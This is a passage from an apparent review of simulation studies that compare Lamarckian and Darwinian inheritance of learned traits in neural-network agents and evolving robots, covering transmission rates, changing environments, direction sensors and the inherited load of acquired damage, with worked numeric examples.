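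The Lamarckian agents adapted to each new set almost immediately, but they never improved from one set to the next. Their fitness fell at each change, every 20 generations, and then recovered, for as long as the simulation ran. The Darwinian agents improved slowly and overtook them at around generation 1,000. Their fitness also rose and fell with the changes, but the swings were smaller and shrank over time.

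Sasaki and Tokoro then tested learning directly by training agents from generations 1, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 on all eight kinds of item for 400 steps. The Lamarckian agents' error rate stayed high whichever generation they came from, while the Darwinian agents' error rate fell. This is better evidence about learning than the fitness curves, because fitness also reflects how well an agent's inborn weights happen to suit the current items. It also shows that the Lamarckian agents failed to gain an ability that the Darwinian agents gained, rather than losing one their ancestors had.

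In the second experiment, agents met the same four kinds of item throughout, but every 50 generations all the food became poison and all the poison became food. The Lamarckian agents did far worse than in the first experiment. Each swap required them to reverse weights that many generations of learning had strengthened, and the next swap came while they were still adapting. The Darwinian agents adapted much more slowly than in the first experiment. Their fitness rose slightly from about generation 1,000, swung widely between about generations 3,000 and 4,700, and then settled near the top of that range. By the end they were almost as fit as in the first experiment.

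No single set of weights can be right both before and after a swap, so the Darwinian agents could not have been born with the answer. Their error rate at birth never fell over the generations, but agents in later generations made fewer errors soon after they began to learn. Sasaki and Tokoro concluded that evolution had improved the ability to learn the task rather than the ability to perform it.

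*Design, Evaluation and Comparison of Evolution and Reinforcement Learning Models* (Mclean, 2001) found the same ordering in other simulations with learning networks. In separate simulations, the fitness consequences of behaviour either stayed the same or alternated every 25 generations, every 7, or every generation. Lamarckian inheritance was highly effective in the stable environment, while Darwinian inheritance coped best with instability. Mclean attributes this to Darwinian inheritance keeping two kinds of knowledge apart, with genes holding what is true of the environment over many generations and learning supplying what is true of it now. However, *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) reports the opposite pattern for robots.

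### Partial transmission

Passing on everything can hamper later learning. In the one-number example, whether passing on only a little is safe depends on how little. Suppose that the two conditions alternate every 20 generations and that selection has already placed the Darwinian lineage at 0. The last two columns of the table show how many generations in each period fail to reach the target, and by how much in total.

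| Transmission rate | Distance of the starting point from 0 when conditions change | Generations that fall short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8 |

At a transmission rate of 0.01, the starting point moves so little in 20 generations that both targets stay within reach. At 0.1, it moves far enough to put the other target out of reach, then takes five generations to come back. Full transmission does less harm than a rate of 0.1 because the lineage recovers after one poor generation.

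Sasaki and Tokoro (1999), in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance*, varied the rate at which learned traits were inherited in their food-and-poison simulations. When conditions changed, populations with lower rates were steadier and stayed better able to adapt, and those with a rate of zero adapted best. In unchanging conditions, populations with a high rate did much better.

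Paenke and colleagues (2007) used a simpler model to find out why. The environment alternates between two conditions, each favouring a different phenotype. An individual with the favoured phenotype leaves on average twice as many offspring as one with the other. Each of 100 asexual individuals inherits a number between 0 and 1 that sets its inborn tendency towards one phenotype or the other. Learning raises the probability of developing the favoured phenotype, and the transmission rate sets how much of this gain the offspring inherit. Mutations have a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so nearly all rapid change in the inherited number comes from the transmission of learning.

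They tried 21 transmission rates, from 0 to 1, with conditions that lasted between 1 and 200 generations, two strengths of learning, and changes at regular or random times. They ran the simulation 25 times for each combination and averaged fitness over generations 1,000 to 2,000. Fitness was highest with no transmission when conditions changed quickly, and with full transmission when they changed slowly. At intermediate speeds, fitness was lowest at a transmission rate between 0 and 1. For example, with regular changes every 20 generations and weaker learning, the worst rate was 0.4. The worst rate was lower when conditions lasted longer.

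Paenke explains this valley geometrically. Let *d* be the distance between an individual's inherited number and the best one for current conditions. For the weaker form of learning, Paenke assumes that expected fitness is 2 − *d*². A lineage that stays in the middle, at *d* = 0.5, has a fitness of 1.75 in both conditions. A lineage that moves back and forth loses more fitness when it is farther from the best number than it gains when it is closer, because the curve gets steeper with distance. Its fitness is 1.91 at a distance of 0.3 and 1.51 at 0.7, an average of 1.71.

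Let *S* be the distance a lineage could cover, at a steady speed, between one change and the next. If *S* is at most 1, the lineage swings evenly about the middle and its average fitness is

1.75 − *S*²/12.

The low point is 1.67, at *S* = 1, where the lineage arrives at the best value just as that value becomes the worst. If *S* is greater than 1, the lineage has time to arrive and stay, and its average fitness is

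2 − 1/(3*S*).

This exceeds 1.75 when *S* is above 4/3, meaning the lineage spends more than a quarter of its time at the optimum. Stronger learning raises this requirement because an individual born in the middle then does nearly as well as one born at the optimum. With the stronger form of learning in Paenke's simulations, where fitness is 2 − *d*⁴, a lineage that follows each change has to spend 69 percent of its time at the optimum to do better than one that stays put.

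The fitness valley can keep a population from evolving inheritance of learned traits even where full inheritance would be best. Paenke and colleagues let the transmission rate itself evolve, with 100 runs for each duration of conditions. High rates evolved in most runs once conditions lasted 15 generations or more if populations started with a mixture of rates, but only at 25 generations or more if they started with no transmission. Between those durations, small increases from zero lowered fitness, and the populations that started there did not cross the valley. A germline barrier could therefore persist in some environments solely because every small step away from it lowers fitness.

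Mclean tested several hybrids in neural networks. Some mixed Darwinian and Lamarckian agents in one population, and others had a separate degree of inheritance for each connection. According to Mclean, such hybrids coped with both stable and unstable environments by adjusting how much they inherited.

### What happens to learning itself

So far, "the ability to learn" has meant a good starting point, but evolution can also change how strongly individuals learn. In a third experiment, Paenke and colleagues fixed the transmission rate and let the strength of learning evolve, with no penalty for learning more. When conditions stayed the same for less than about 60 generations, populations with full transmission evolved stronger learning than populations with none, because they had to make up for bad starts. Under longer-lasting conditions, full transmission led to weaker learning than none,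 because most offspring started close to the optimum and gained little from learning.

In this model, inheriting learned traits weakened selection for learning in the environments where inheritance was most useful, and the weaker learning would show only when conditions changed. The effect was modest, as the average evolved strength of learning was above 0.86 in every case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

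*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger loss under rapid change. Its agents controlled a simulated running animal through a network with more than 10,000 connection weights. Each agent's life had ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, and the goal alternated between running forwards and running backwards from one episode to the next. Agents with Darwinian inheritance returned to their inborn weights at the start of each episode and passed those weights on. Lamarckian agents kept learning on the same weights through all ten episodes and passed on the final ones. The populations, of 500 agents each, also evolved their learning rate, which sets how far each experience changes the weights.

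The Lamarckian agents learned only to run backwards and did worse than agents that did not learn at all. Learners with Darwinian inheritance could run either way and did best. Evolution nearly switched off learning in the Lamarckian population, whose learning rate fell to about 0.00001, the lowest in the experiment. Among learners with Darwinian inheritance, the rate rose to between 0.005 and 0.01. The Lamarckian rate probably fell because each episode's learning undid the previous episode's, so an agent that had settled on one direction kept more of its reward by learning less. This cannot happen in Paenke's model, because each individual meets only one condition in its life and learning always helps it.

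The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about inheritance. The Lamarckian agents carried their weights from one episode to the next as well as from parent to offspring, so part of their failure may come from learning conflicting tasks in sequence within a single life. The comparison also uses only five evolutionary runs, two for each kind of learner and one without learning.

In a second task from the same work, networks had to fit a sine wave from ten sample points, and each life brought waves of different heights and phases. Evolution without transmission produced a good starting point for learning, a network that already traced a sine wave at birth and matched a particular new wave after five learning steps. Although it had no more information about any particular wave, it adapted faster than a network that had received ordinary training on such waves.

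### Why slow adaptation can preserve flexibility

A population can also lose flexibility through ordinary genetic change, if it adapts too completely between one change and the next. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, modelled individuals that develop a trait according to

trait = baseline + slope × cue.

The slope measures plasticity, so an individual with a slope of zero develops the same trait whatever the cue. There are ten environmental states, each with its own cue and best trait, and a single combination of baseline and slope produces the best trait in all ten. Plasticity carries a fitness penalty proportional to the slope. An individual with a slope of zero and the right baseline for one environment is therefore fitter there than a plastic one, but the plastic individual does better across all ten.

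When conditions changed every 4,000 generations on average, a population of 1,000 adapted in two phases. It first moved towards the new best trait, partly by evolving a useful slope, and also became better suited to past environments. Once it reached that trait, selection removed the slope because it carried a penalty, and the population lost its fit to every other environment. When conditions changed every generation, the second phase never began. The population evolved the slope that suited all ten environments, even though each individual met only one of them and selection within each environment penalised plasticity.

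Rago and colleagues showed that the effect of rapid change does not depend on selection between plastic and non-plastic lineages over several environments. They repeated the simulation with only one lineage at a time, so that each new mutation either replaced the existing type at once or disappeared, and the outcome was the same. They then kept the slow rate of change, with 4,000 generations per environment, but reduced the typical size of mutations from 0.01 to 0.0001. Plasticity now evolved, though it took much longer. Rapid change and small mutations both limit how much a population changes genetically within one environment, and this amount determined whether plasticity evolved.

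Rago and colleagues compare it to the learning rate in machine learning. A system that adjusts fully to each example ends up fitting the last one, while a system that adjusts slightly each time ends up close to the best fit for all of them. The table above shows the same averaging at a transmission rate of 0.01. Inherited learning increases how much a lineage's starting point changes within each environment, so it should make the second phase, and the loss of plasticity, more likely. However, Rago and colleagues did not model inherited learning, and plasticity in their simulations means responding to a reliable cue, not learning from experience.

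Rago and colleagues' result also depends on plasticity having some disadvantage within each environment. Without one, selection doesn't remove plasticity, and it evolves however fast or slowly the environment changes. Few studies of living organisms have found that merely being plastic lowers fitness. Rago and colleagues reply that other disadvantages, such as responding to cues that are sometimes wrong, would have the same effect.

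### When old conditions come back

A starting point suited to many conditions is valuable only if the lineage will meet those conditions again. Paenke and colleagues limit their conclusion to environments that move back and forth, where a population can settle at a value from which it can learn to suit each condition. If conditions change quickly but keep moving in one direction, the middle of the past range is soon far from current conditions, and inheriting what parents learned may still help.

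For the inheritance of learned traits to do harm, recurring conditions must also differ enough to conflict. In a further experiment by Fernando and colleagues, the simulated animal had to run at a target speed that rose by 0.2 from one episode to the next. Although the whole range of speeds recurred in every life, Lamarckian agents did better than learners with Darwinian inheritance, because the weights learned for one speed were a good start for the next.

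Learning also has to be strong enough to reach every condition from one starting point. If individuals in the one-number example can move only 0.5 in a lifetime, a lineage that always starts at 0 misses the target by 0.5 in every generation, for a total of 10 over 20 generations. A lineage with full transmission misses by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in the three generations after a change and then reaches the target, for a total of 3. It does better because each generation builds on what earlier ones learned.

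The hiding effect described earlier creates a different problem for the argument when learning is very strong. Fernando and colleagues cite an early study by Keesing and Stork, who evolved the starting weights of networks that recognized digits. When the networks learned too much, selection hardly improved those weights.

In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) showed that faster learning can make up for starting without inherited preferences. Their simulated organisms live on a grid, choose between resting, harvesting and dividing, and inherit the preferences among these actions that their parents learned. After 512 inherited updates, Wu and colleagues stopped further updates and, in some runs, erased the preferences of every newborn. Populations that kept their preferences filled at least 95 percent of the grid in all 20 runs, while those with erased preferences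 did so in only 6. When newborns learned four times as fast, both groups reached that level in all 20 runs, after an average of 1,210 rounds with inherited preferences and 1,610 without. Because the rules of this world never change, the experiment measures how much relearning inheritance saves but cannot show whether it later reduces flexibility. Wu and colleagues say that their evidence does not establish any gain in long-term evolvability.

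The Darwinian advantage also takes time to appear. In Sasaki and Tokoro's first experiment, the Lamarckian agents were ahead for about 50 changes before the Darwinian agents benefited from their better starting point. In the second, the Darwinian agents settled only after more than 90 swaps. A lineage that meets fewer changes than that, or has to survive competition in the meantime, may never benefit.

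### Small networks and missing memories

Sasaki and Tokoro's networks had only three units between input and output. With so few, learning the current items almost inevitably changes the weights that handled earlier ones. The organisms in Wu and colleagues' simulation store what they learn in a table with a separate row for each of 128 situations, so learning about one situation does not affect the others. Agents with such a table would probably not have failed Sasaki and Tokoro's first experiment, in which the rule never changed. They could have inherited what their ancestors learned about items that were currently absent, and would eventually have had entries for all eight items. A table would not have helped in the second experiment, because every entry would be wrong after a swap.

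Larger networks have more room to keep old solutions, but room alone may not be enough. Fernando and colleagues' Lamarckian agents had hundreds of times as many connections and still learned to run in only one direction. Engineers have also seen much larger networks become worse at learning after long training on changing tasks. We can't tell from either observation how size affects inherited learning. Testing that would require repeating the food-and-poison comparison and changing only the size of the networks.

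The argument is weakest for lineages that can keep earlier solutions and reuse them. All the Lamarckian agents described here have a single set of weights or a single inherited number, so passing on a new solution overwrites the old one. In the one-number example, a lineage that stored both +1 and −1, and could tell which was needed, would not need to compromise at 0. Bacteria with CRISPR immunity pass on new protection without overwriting the old. They insert a new spacer next to the older ones, so gaining protection against one virus need not remove protection against another.

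A population can also preserve old solutions by remaining varied, which, like bet-hedging, does not require individuals to be good at learning. In *Origins of evolution*, Gaucherel and Jensen (2012) let inheritance rules compete in two models, one without space and one in which populations occupied different places. In changing environments, the rule that did not pass on acquired characters came to dominate. Populations that were better adapted to current conditions failed when conditions changed rapidly, while less adapted ones retained traits that helped populations survive.

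## Which environmental changes make inherited learning harmful

Lineages that inherited learned behaviour did badly when food and poison swapped places in Sasaki and Tokoro's simulations, and when conditions alternated quickly in those of Paenke and colleagues. Simulated robots, however, have often done better with inherited learning, even when their surroundings changed. Much of the disagreement comes from how each change affects the behaviour offspring inherit. A *conflicting change* makes previously successful behaviour harmful, while a *compatible change* leaves it useful enough to give offspring a better start than having no experience.

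### Robots on flat and rugged ground

*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) first tested simulated robots on ground that never changed. The robots are made of blocks and hinges, and a network of oscillators drives the hinges. Because bodies evolve, a newborn's body usually differs from its parents', and each newborn has 280 trials to tune its network for reaching a series of target points. After 30 generations, the Lamarckian populations were about 25 percent fitter than the Darwinian ones, and they had reached the Darwinian populations' final fitness by about generation 14.

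Bodies also became alike sooner in the Lamarckian populations, which Luo and colleagues warned could leave too little variation to cope with a change of environment. They then tested changing terrain in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*. The terrain was flat throughout, rugged throughout, or switched between the two every five or ten generations, starting with either one. The Lamarckian populations were fitter in all six settings. When the terrain started rugged and switched every five generations, they were about 33 percent fitter at the end. Those runs finished with five generations on flat ground, so the populations had time to recover from the last switch before this final measurement.

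When flat ground became rugged, the Lamarckian populations' fitness dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. The Darwinian populations' fitness kept falling for another generation or two, and they struggled to recover. When rugged ground became flat, neither lost much fitness. A way of moving that copes with bumps probably also works on flat ground, while one tuned to flat ground may fail on rugged ground. Switching between the same two terrains can therefore be a compatible change in one direction and a partly conflicting one in the other.

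These robots never had to relearn which way to turn, because their controllers received the direction of the target and a built-in rule slowed the hinges on that side. If each robot had needed to learn by trial where the target was, moving the target between generations could have made the learning it inherited from its parents harmful.

The group also built four of the best robots, two from each system, and ran them on real flat and rugged ground. The Lamarckian robots' fitness was about 35 percent lower than in simulation, and the Darwinian robots' was about 47 percent lower. Moving from a simulator to real ground is a change of environment, but two robots of each kind are too few to show that inherited learning caused the difference.

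Inherited controllers also have to work in new bodies. Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues (2019), in *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, found that inheriting tuned controllers helped robots learn to move even though their bodies differed from their parents'. The group had earlier found that this benefit correlated strongly with how much of the parents' controller structure the offspring retained.

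### Agents in a scrambled environment

Thomsen and Rasmussen also found an advantage for inherited learning when the string of bits their agents had to match changed over time. An agent learned by flipping one of its bits at random, then flipping it back if the agent gathered resources more slowly. In one set of 20 simulations, each of the environment's ten bits had a one-half chance of flipping every 100 time steps. Agents typically needed 40 to 50 steps to gather enough resources to divide, so each environment lasted two or three generations.

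| Agents | Average match after learning | Average match of the inherited string |
|---|---|---|
| Learn and transmit | 67% | 60% |
| Learn without transmitting | 60% | 51% |
| Do not learn | 52% | 52% |

This kind of change is neither compatible nor conflicting. Suppose a parent matches every bit of the environment, and each bit then flips with probability *e*. Its offspring match a share 1 − *e* of the bits on average, whereas a random string matches half. When *e* is 0.5, offspring born just after the change start no worse than random strings, and later offspring benefit from what their parents have learned since. Inherited learning would leave offspring worse off than random strings only if more than half the bits flipped. When few bits flipped, the change always favoured the Lamarckian agents.

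Lamarckian agents could still lose because they bred more slowly. Thomsen and Rasmussen put 100 non-learners, 100 learners that did not transmit their learning, and 100 Lamarckian agents into one population and let them compete until only one type remained. They assumed that an organism needs extra resources to copy its learning mechanism, and still more to copy the mechanism that writes learning into its genotype. When all three types needed the same resources to divide, the Lamarckian agents won in changing environments. The other two types won under large, frequent changes once non-transmitting learners needed at least 1.2 times the resources of non-learners, and Lamarckian agents at least 1.2 times those of non-transmitting learners. When learning and replication both took a lot of resources, non-learners won in changing environments, while Lamarckian agents still often won in constant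 or nearly constant ones.

In populations containing only one type, by contrast, inherited learning did best under fast change and worst under slow change, because agents that had already found a good string kept using resources to learn. Predicting the winner therefore requires knowing how many resources learning and replication use, not just how fast the environment changes. Thomsen and Rasmussen had so many combinations to cover that they did not repeat the competitions enough to make the boundaries between winners statistically reliable.

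### Rough ground and reversed goals

*Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which simulated robots had to catch a box that fell from a random position and carry it. Offspring that started with their parent's eight best controllers did better than offspring that inherited one untrained controller, even though the box's position varied. The paper leaves the reason to later work.

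De Bruin and colleagues then tested robots in changing environments, varying whether the changes conflicted and whether the robots could tell what the new conditions required. Each robot is a flat body of 5 to 25 squares, some rigid, some soft, and some able to stretch and shrink. Every square contains a copy of the same small network, so one controller can operate any body. The network has 321 adjustable numbers and receives the speed and size of its own square and the neighbouring squares, a repeating clock signal, and a signal that shows whether its square is touching the ground.

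Each population contained 100 robots, and in each generation 100 mutated offspring replaced them all. The experiments lasted 100 generations, with 20 runs per setting. Each robot had 50 episodes of 500 time steps to improve its controller, and its fitness was the distance it covered in the required direction during its best episode.

De Bruin and colleagues used two learning methods. Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of how well untried controllers might perform, then tests those whose predicted performance is high or uncertain. Reinforcement learning starts with one controller and adjusts it every five time steps towards actions that should earn more reward. Bayesian optimization searches more widely, while reinforcement learning is better at refining a controller that already works.

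Under Lamarckian inheritance, offspring using Bayesian optimization first retested their parent's eight best controllers, while those using reinforcement learning started with the controller their parent had at the start of its best episode. Darwinian offspring inherited a mutated copy of the controller their parent was born with. The comparison between Lamarckian and Darwinian inheritance is cleaner for reinforcement learning, because offspring inherited one controller under either scheme.

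The first setting was rugged ground whose steps up and down changed at random between generations. De Bruin and colleagues tested four amounts of change, including none. Inherited learning helped at every amount, but most when the ground stayed the same. They attribute the benefit on changing ground to the robots' ability to use much the same movement on different rugged ground.

The robots then moved on flat ground, where the required direction reversed every generation and no signal showed which way to go. The Darwinian populations now did better than the Lamarckian ones under both learning methods. Lamarckian robots using reinforcement learning did worst of the four groups, probably because they inherited a controller tuned for the wrong direction and had to correct it step by step. Bayesian optimization could recover more easily by testing very different controllers.

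Finally, de Bruin and colleagues gave the network another input indicating the required direction. Inherited learning now did better under both methods, and the Lamarckian robots using reinforcement learning went from worst to best. The sensor did not help the Darwinian populations.

### Why a sensor makes learning worth inheriting

Without the sensor, no controller could do well in both directions, because its input was the same whether the goal was on the left or the right. De Bruin and colleagues showed this by testing ten bodies with ten random controllers each. A controller that moved a robot 3 units to the right would score 3 when the goal was on the right and −3 when it was on the left. Every controller therefore averaged exactly zero over the two directions. With the sensor, controllers received a different input for each direction, and some did well in both.

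The required direction stayed the same throughout each robot's life, so no robot could learn from its own experience how its behaviour should change when the sensor reading changed. A lineage could, by combining lessons from generations with opposite goals. Suppose behaviour is

*b* + *w* × cue,

where the cue is +1 or −1 and the right behaviour equals the cue. The number *b* is a fixed habit, and *w* is how strongly behaviour depends on the sensor. Each robot learns the right behaviour for its own generation by splitting the correction equally between the two numbers.

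The first robot starts with *b* and *w* at 0, but its behaviour should be +1, so it raises each to 0.5. Its offspring meet a cue of −1. Their behaviour at birth is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is 1 too high. They correct this by lowering *b* to 0 and raising *w* to 1. Every later generation inherits the rule "move the way the sensor points", which is right in both directions.

| Generation | Right behaviour | At birth, learning not inherited | At birth, learning inherited, no sensor | At birth, learning inherited, with sensor |
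|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Without a sensor, each generation inherits exactly the wrong habit. A sensor lets the second generation correct the first generation's habit while keeping the part of its learning that was right. If offspring do not inherit learning, each generation starts again from 0, and the sensor does not help at birth. Selection could eventually favour robots born with *w* close to 1, but 100 generations were apparently too few for this in de Bruin and colleagues' much larger networks.

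In the growth-rate model, an accurate cue made inheritance less valuable because both provided information about the same optimum. For the robots, the cue showed which way to go and inheritance provided the ability to act on it, so each made the other more valuable. This may also explain the catching result, since the robots could sense the distance to the falling box and so could inherit a way of moving towards it wherever it fell.

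### How well newborns perform before they learn

A robot's final fitness depends on its body, what it inherited and what it learned, and 50 episodes of learning may repair a bad start or improve a good one. Testing the inherited controller before any learning isolates the initial effect of inheritance and shows directly whether the parents' experience still suits the offspring's conditions.

In de Bruin and colleagues' experiments with alternating directions, inherited controllers in the Darwinian populations scored about zero before learning, with or without a sensor. In the Lamarckian populations, inherited controllers without a sensor worked poorly, especially under reinforcement learning. Those with a sensor also worked poorly at first, but after a few generations they suited the new direction from birth, as in the worked example. This result supports the explanation that lineages learned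 to use the sensor, whereas better final fitness alone could have come from faster learning or better bodies.

The scores before learning overstate how well Bayesian optimization does relative to reinforcement learning, because its score comes from the best of eight inherited controllers, one of which may suit the new direction by luck. Reinforcement learning has only one inherited controller, so its score shows more clearly how misleading the inheritance was.

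Luo and colleagues used the same kind of test on unchanging ground, where Lamarckian newborns did better both before and after learning. When they gave newborns random bodies instead of inherited ones, the improvement from learning still grew over the generations, but more slowly. They suggest that the inherited controllers had become robust, meaning they were a good basis for learning in many bodies. A score at birth cannot measure this benefit, or the better learning that Sasaki and Tokoro's Darwinian agents evolved.

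### What conflict and sensing do not explain

Conflict explains why inherited learning helped Fernando and colleagues' simulated animal when its target speed changed but not when its target direction did. It also explains why inherited learning was harmful when food and poison swapped places.

But inherited learning also held back Sasaki and Tokoro's agents when only the available items changed. The rule for telling food from poison stayed the same, so the conflict came from the shortcuts the agents had learned. Whether a change conflicts with inherited learning therefore depends on what individuals learn as well as on what the environment requires. The rugged-ground result may depend on the robots having learned a general way of walking rather than the position of each bump.

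The length of an experiment matters too. Sasaki and Tokoro's Darwinian agents took about 1,000 generations to overtake the Lamarckian ones in that experiment. The robots on flat and rugged ground evolved for only 30 generations and met at most five changes, and De Bruin and colleagues' robots evolved for 100 generations. With more time, Darwinian populations in both robot experiments might eventually have found a better starting point for learning on changing terrain.

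The benefit of a good start also depends on how much time there is to learn. When robots with eight fixed bodies had many more trials at the catching task, those without inherited controllers gradually caught up with the others. An inherited controller mattered most when each robot had only 50 trials. More trials might also let offspring recover from a misleading inheritance, but the alternating-direction experiments did not vary the number of trials.

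De Bruin and colleagues call the reversals unpredictable when the robots had no sensor to detect them, but the direction reversed every generation. The direction a parent learned was always wrong for its children, but a lineage could have succeeded by passing learned controllers to grandchildren, for whom the direction was always right. The worms that prepared their offspring for the opposite oxygen level exploited this kind of regularity. Random reversals would harm ordinary Lamarckian inheritance less than strict alternation, because a parent's controller would be right half the time if each direction were equally likely in every generation.

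### Changes that remain untested

De Bruin and colleagues reversed the direction every generation, which is the worst possible timing for offspring that copy their parents. With a reversal every 20 generations, newborns would inherit the right direction 19 times out of 20. Paenke and colleagues' results suggest that inherited learning would then do better than with a reversal every generation, and would beat Darwinian inheritance if each direction lasted long enough. The number of generations needed would depend on how quickly robots could unlearn the old direction, so it might differ between the two learning methods.

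The direction sensor was also always accurate. If it gave every robot the same wrong reading, the whole population would go the wrong way, and the harm would be greater the better the lineage had learned to rely on it. If the sensor's error rate replaces the chance of change in the wet-and-dry model, the sensor must be more reliable when a wrong start does more harm.

In all these robot experiments, offspring inherited learned improvements only in their controllers. Bodies evolved through mutation and selection, with recombination in some cases. If new conditions required a different body, a controller tuned to the old body might lead selection to favour bodies that suited that controller, delaying the change. De Bruin and colleagues suggest experiments in environments that require new bodies.

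Bodies can also retain effects of earlier conditions even when learning is not inherited. In *The impact of environmental history on evolved robot properties*, Miras and Eiben (2019) found that robots that evolved while one environment gradually turned into another had very different bodies and behaviour from robots that evolved only in the second. Introducing a difficult environment gradually also helped robots reach higher fitness. Abrupt and gradual changes may therefore lead to different results even when they start and end with the same conditions.

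## What happens when acquired damage is inherited

If a lineage passed on everything its members acquired, offspring would inherit damage, such as a broken wing, along with learning. Inherited learning can be harmful when conditions change, but inherited damage is a handicap whether or not they do.

### The argument from injuries

The biologist Richard Dawkins argues in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that the vast majority of acquired characters are injuries, because bodies wear out with age. If some process copied the adult's state into the plan for the next generation, offspring would inherit broken legs and smallpox scars along with toughened feet and suntans, and each generation would start life more decrepit than the last. More accurate copying would not prevent this. In Dawkins's example, a homeowner knocks down an interior wall, and a new blueprint drawn by measuring the house accurately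 records the change, whether or not it improved the house.

*John Maynard Smith* (Korthof, 1999), a collection of book reviews, reports that the evolutionary biologist had some sympathy for an essay defending the inheritance of acquired characters, but remarked that such inheritance would mean we were all born with cancer. Cancer begins as a change in a body cell, which passes it to its daughter cells. If body cells also passed their changes to eggs and sperm, a tumour in one ancestor could affect every later generation. The objection is strongest against a lineage that passes on every kind of change, because one that passed on only some kinds could exclude those that cause cancer.

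Dawkins accepts that acquired characters could in principle be passed on selectively, and that evolution might speed up if offspring inherited what their parents had learned. But some mechanism would have to distinguish improvements from injuries.

### What could separate improvements from injuries

Lamm and Jablonka distinguish changes that happen to a body from changes that its own activity produces. A newly shattered bone is an example of the first kind. The second kind includes a healed bone, which is produced by repair processes that usually help animals survive fractures, and a meerkat's skill in handling scorpions, which comes from learning. A lineage that passed on only the second kind would leave out many injuries, but it would still pass on some changes that offspring would be better off without, such as a bone that healed crooked.

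Dawkins argues that any improvement through acquired characters depends on earlier Darwinian selection, because the body's responses need not be improvements. Parts of most machines wear thin when they rub against something, but the skin on a barefoot runner's soles thickens. Dawkins explains that natural selection favoured ancestors whose skin happened to respond this way. Learning also depends on past selection. Animals learn to avoid what hurts, which protects them only because selection has made injuries painful. With enough veterinary care, a breeder could probably produce animals that enjoyed being injured, and their offspring would be better off not inheriting what their parents had learned.

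However, animals can also acquire improvements that past selection did not specifically prepare them for. Lamm and Jablonka describe responses that are new to a lineage, such as a handicapped goat walking on its hind legs. Such responses can arise when an animal tries many variations and keeps the few that work. Selection shaped this general ability, but not the particular solution. A lineage that passed on whatever its members found rewarding could therefore transmit solutions that no ancestor had needed. It would also transmit rewarding but harmful habits, such as a taste for a food that slowly poisons the animal.

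Some selection may take place among germ cells. *Epigenetic resetting in the human germ line entails histone modification remodeling* points to several processes in mammals, including the death of early germ cells and the loss of many egg cells before birth, that may stop disadvantageous traits from spreading. The paper also suggests that removing chemical marks that silence DNA may help expose defective cells. Without those marks, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places may become active, and the affected cells may then die. This is still a hypothesis, and such a filter could catch only faults that affect a germ cell, so it would miss an acquired trait such as a bad habit.

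### How inherited load builds up

Even without a filter, inheritance can be worthwhile if lineages pass on only part of what they acquire. Suppose each life adds a benefit *b*, which is useful until conditions change, and a harm *d*, which remains harmful even after they change. Conditions stay the same from one generation to the next with probability *p*, and parents pass on a share *r* of both the benefit and the harm they have at the end of life. Unlike the earlier transmission rate *τ*, *r* applies to what parents inherited as well as what they acquired, so old changes fade over generations.

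If newborns have an average inherited benefit *B*, their own lives raise it to *B* + *b*. The next generation receives a share *r* of this, which is still useful with probability *p*. The average therefore settles where *B* = *rp*(*B* + *b*), which gives

inherited benefit = *rpb*/(1 − *rp*).

The *inherited load* is the loss of fitness from harmful acquired changes that a lineage has passed down and accumulated. It follows the same rule, except that the harm persists when conditions change:

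inherited load = *rd*/(1 − *r*).

The table uses *b* = 5, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, so each lifetime brings five times as much benefit as damage, and conditions last five generations on average.

| Share passed on | Inherited benefit | Inherited load | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.3 | 1 | +2.3 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 9/10 | 12.9 | 9 | +3.9 |
| 15/16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 99/100 | 19.0 | 99 | −80 |

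A lineage does best when it passes on 5/6 of what it acquires, and above 15/16 it would do better to pass on nothing. The benefit can never exceed 20, because changing conditions keep making old learning useless. But the load of inherited damage has no upper limit, and if the lineage passes on everything, the load grows by 1 in every generation.

In this example, damage limits how much inheritance is worthwhile because it outlasts the benefits. If conditions never changed, *p* would be 1 and the net effect would be *r*(*b* − *d*)/(1 − *r*), which rises with *r* as long as the benefit acquired in each life exceeds the damage. When conditions change, passing on a little is worthwhile only if *pb* is greater than *d*, which for the numbers above means *p* must be greater than 0.2.

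Full transmission also has an early advantage that it later loses, so it would rank first in an experiment that lasted ten generations. Starting with no inherited changes, a lineage with full transmission reaches a peak net effect of 8.8 after seven generations, when a lineage that passes on 5/6 has reached only 5.8. The lineage with full transmission falls behind at generation 14, and from generation 20 it is worse off than one with no inheritance.

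Even an imperfect filter would be valuable. If parents passed on 9/10 of their benefits but only half of their damage, the net effect would be 11.9, more than twice the best result without a filter. Repairing part of the damage before offspring inherit it has the same effect as a filter.

### How selection limits the load

The example uses averages and leaves out selection between lineages. Individuals inherit different amounts of damage, and those that inherit less tend to leave more offspring, which lowers the load.

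Suppose each individual suffers one injury on average, too late in life to affect its own reproduction, and the number varies at random. Each injury an individual inherited reduces its number of offspring by a share *s*. In a large population, the average number of inherited injuries settles at

*rd*/(1 − *r*(1 − *s*)),

where *d* is now the average number of new injuries per life. With *s* = 0.1 and 5/6 of injuries passed on, newborns inherit 3.3 injuries on average, compared with 5 if selection did nothing. Under full transmission, the number stops at 10 instead of growing without limit.

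With an average of 10 inherited injuries, the population still produces only 37 percent as many offspring per generation as it would if newborns inherited none. Milder injuries would not help in the long run, because selection would remove them more slowly. If each injury reduced the number of offspring by 1 percent instead of 10, newborns would inherit 100 on average, and the population would again produce 37 percent as many offspring.

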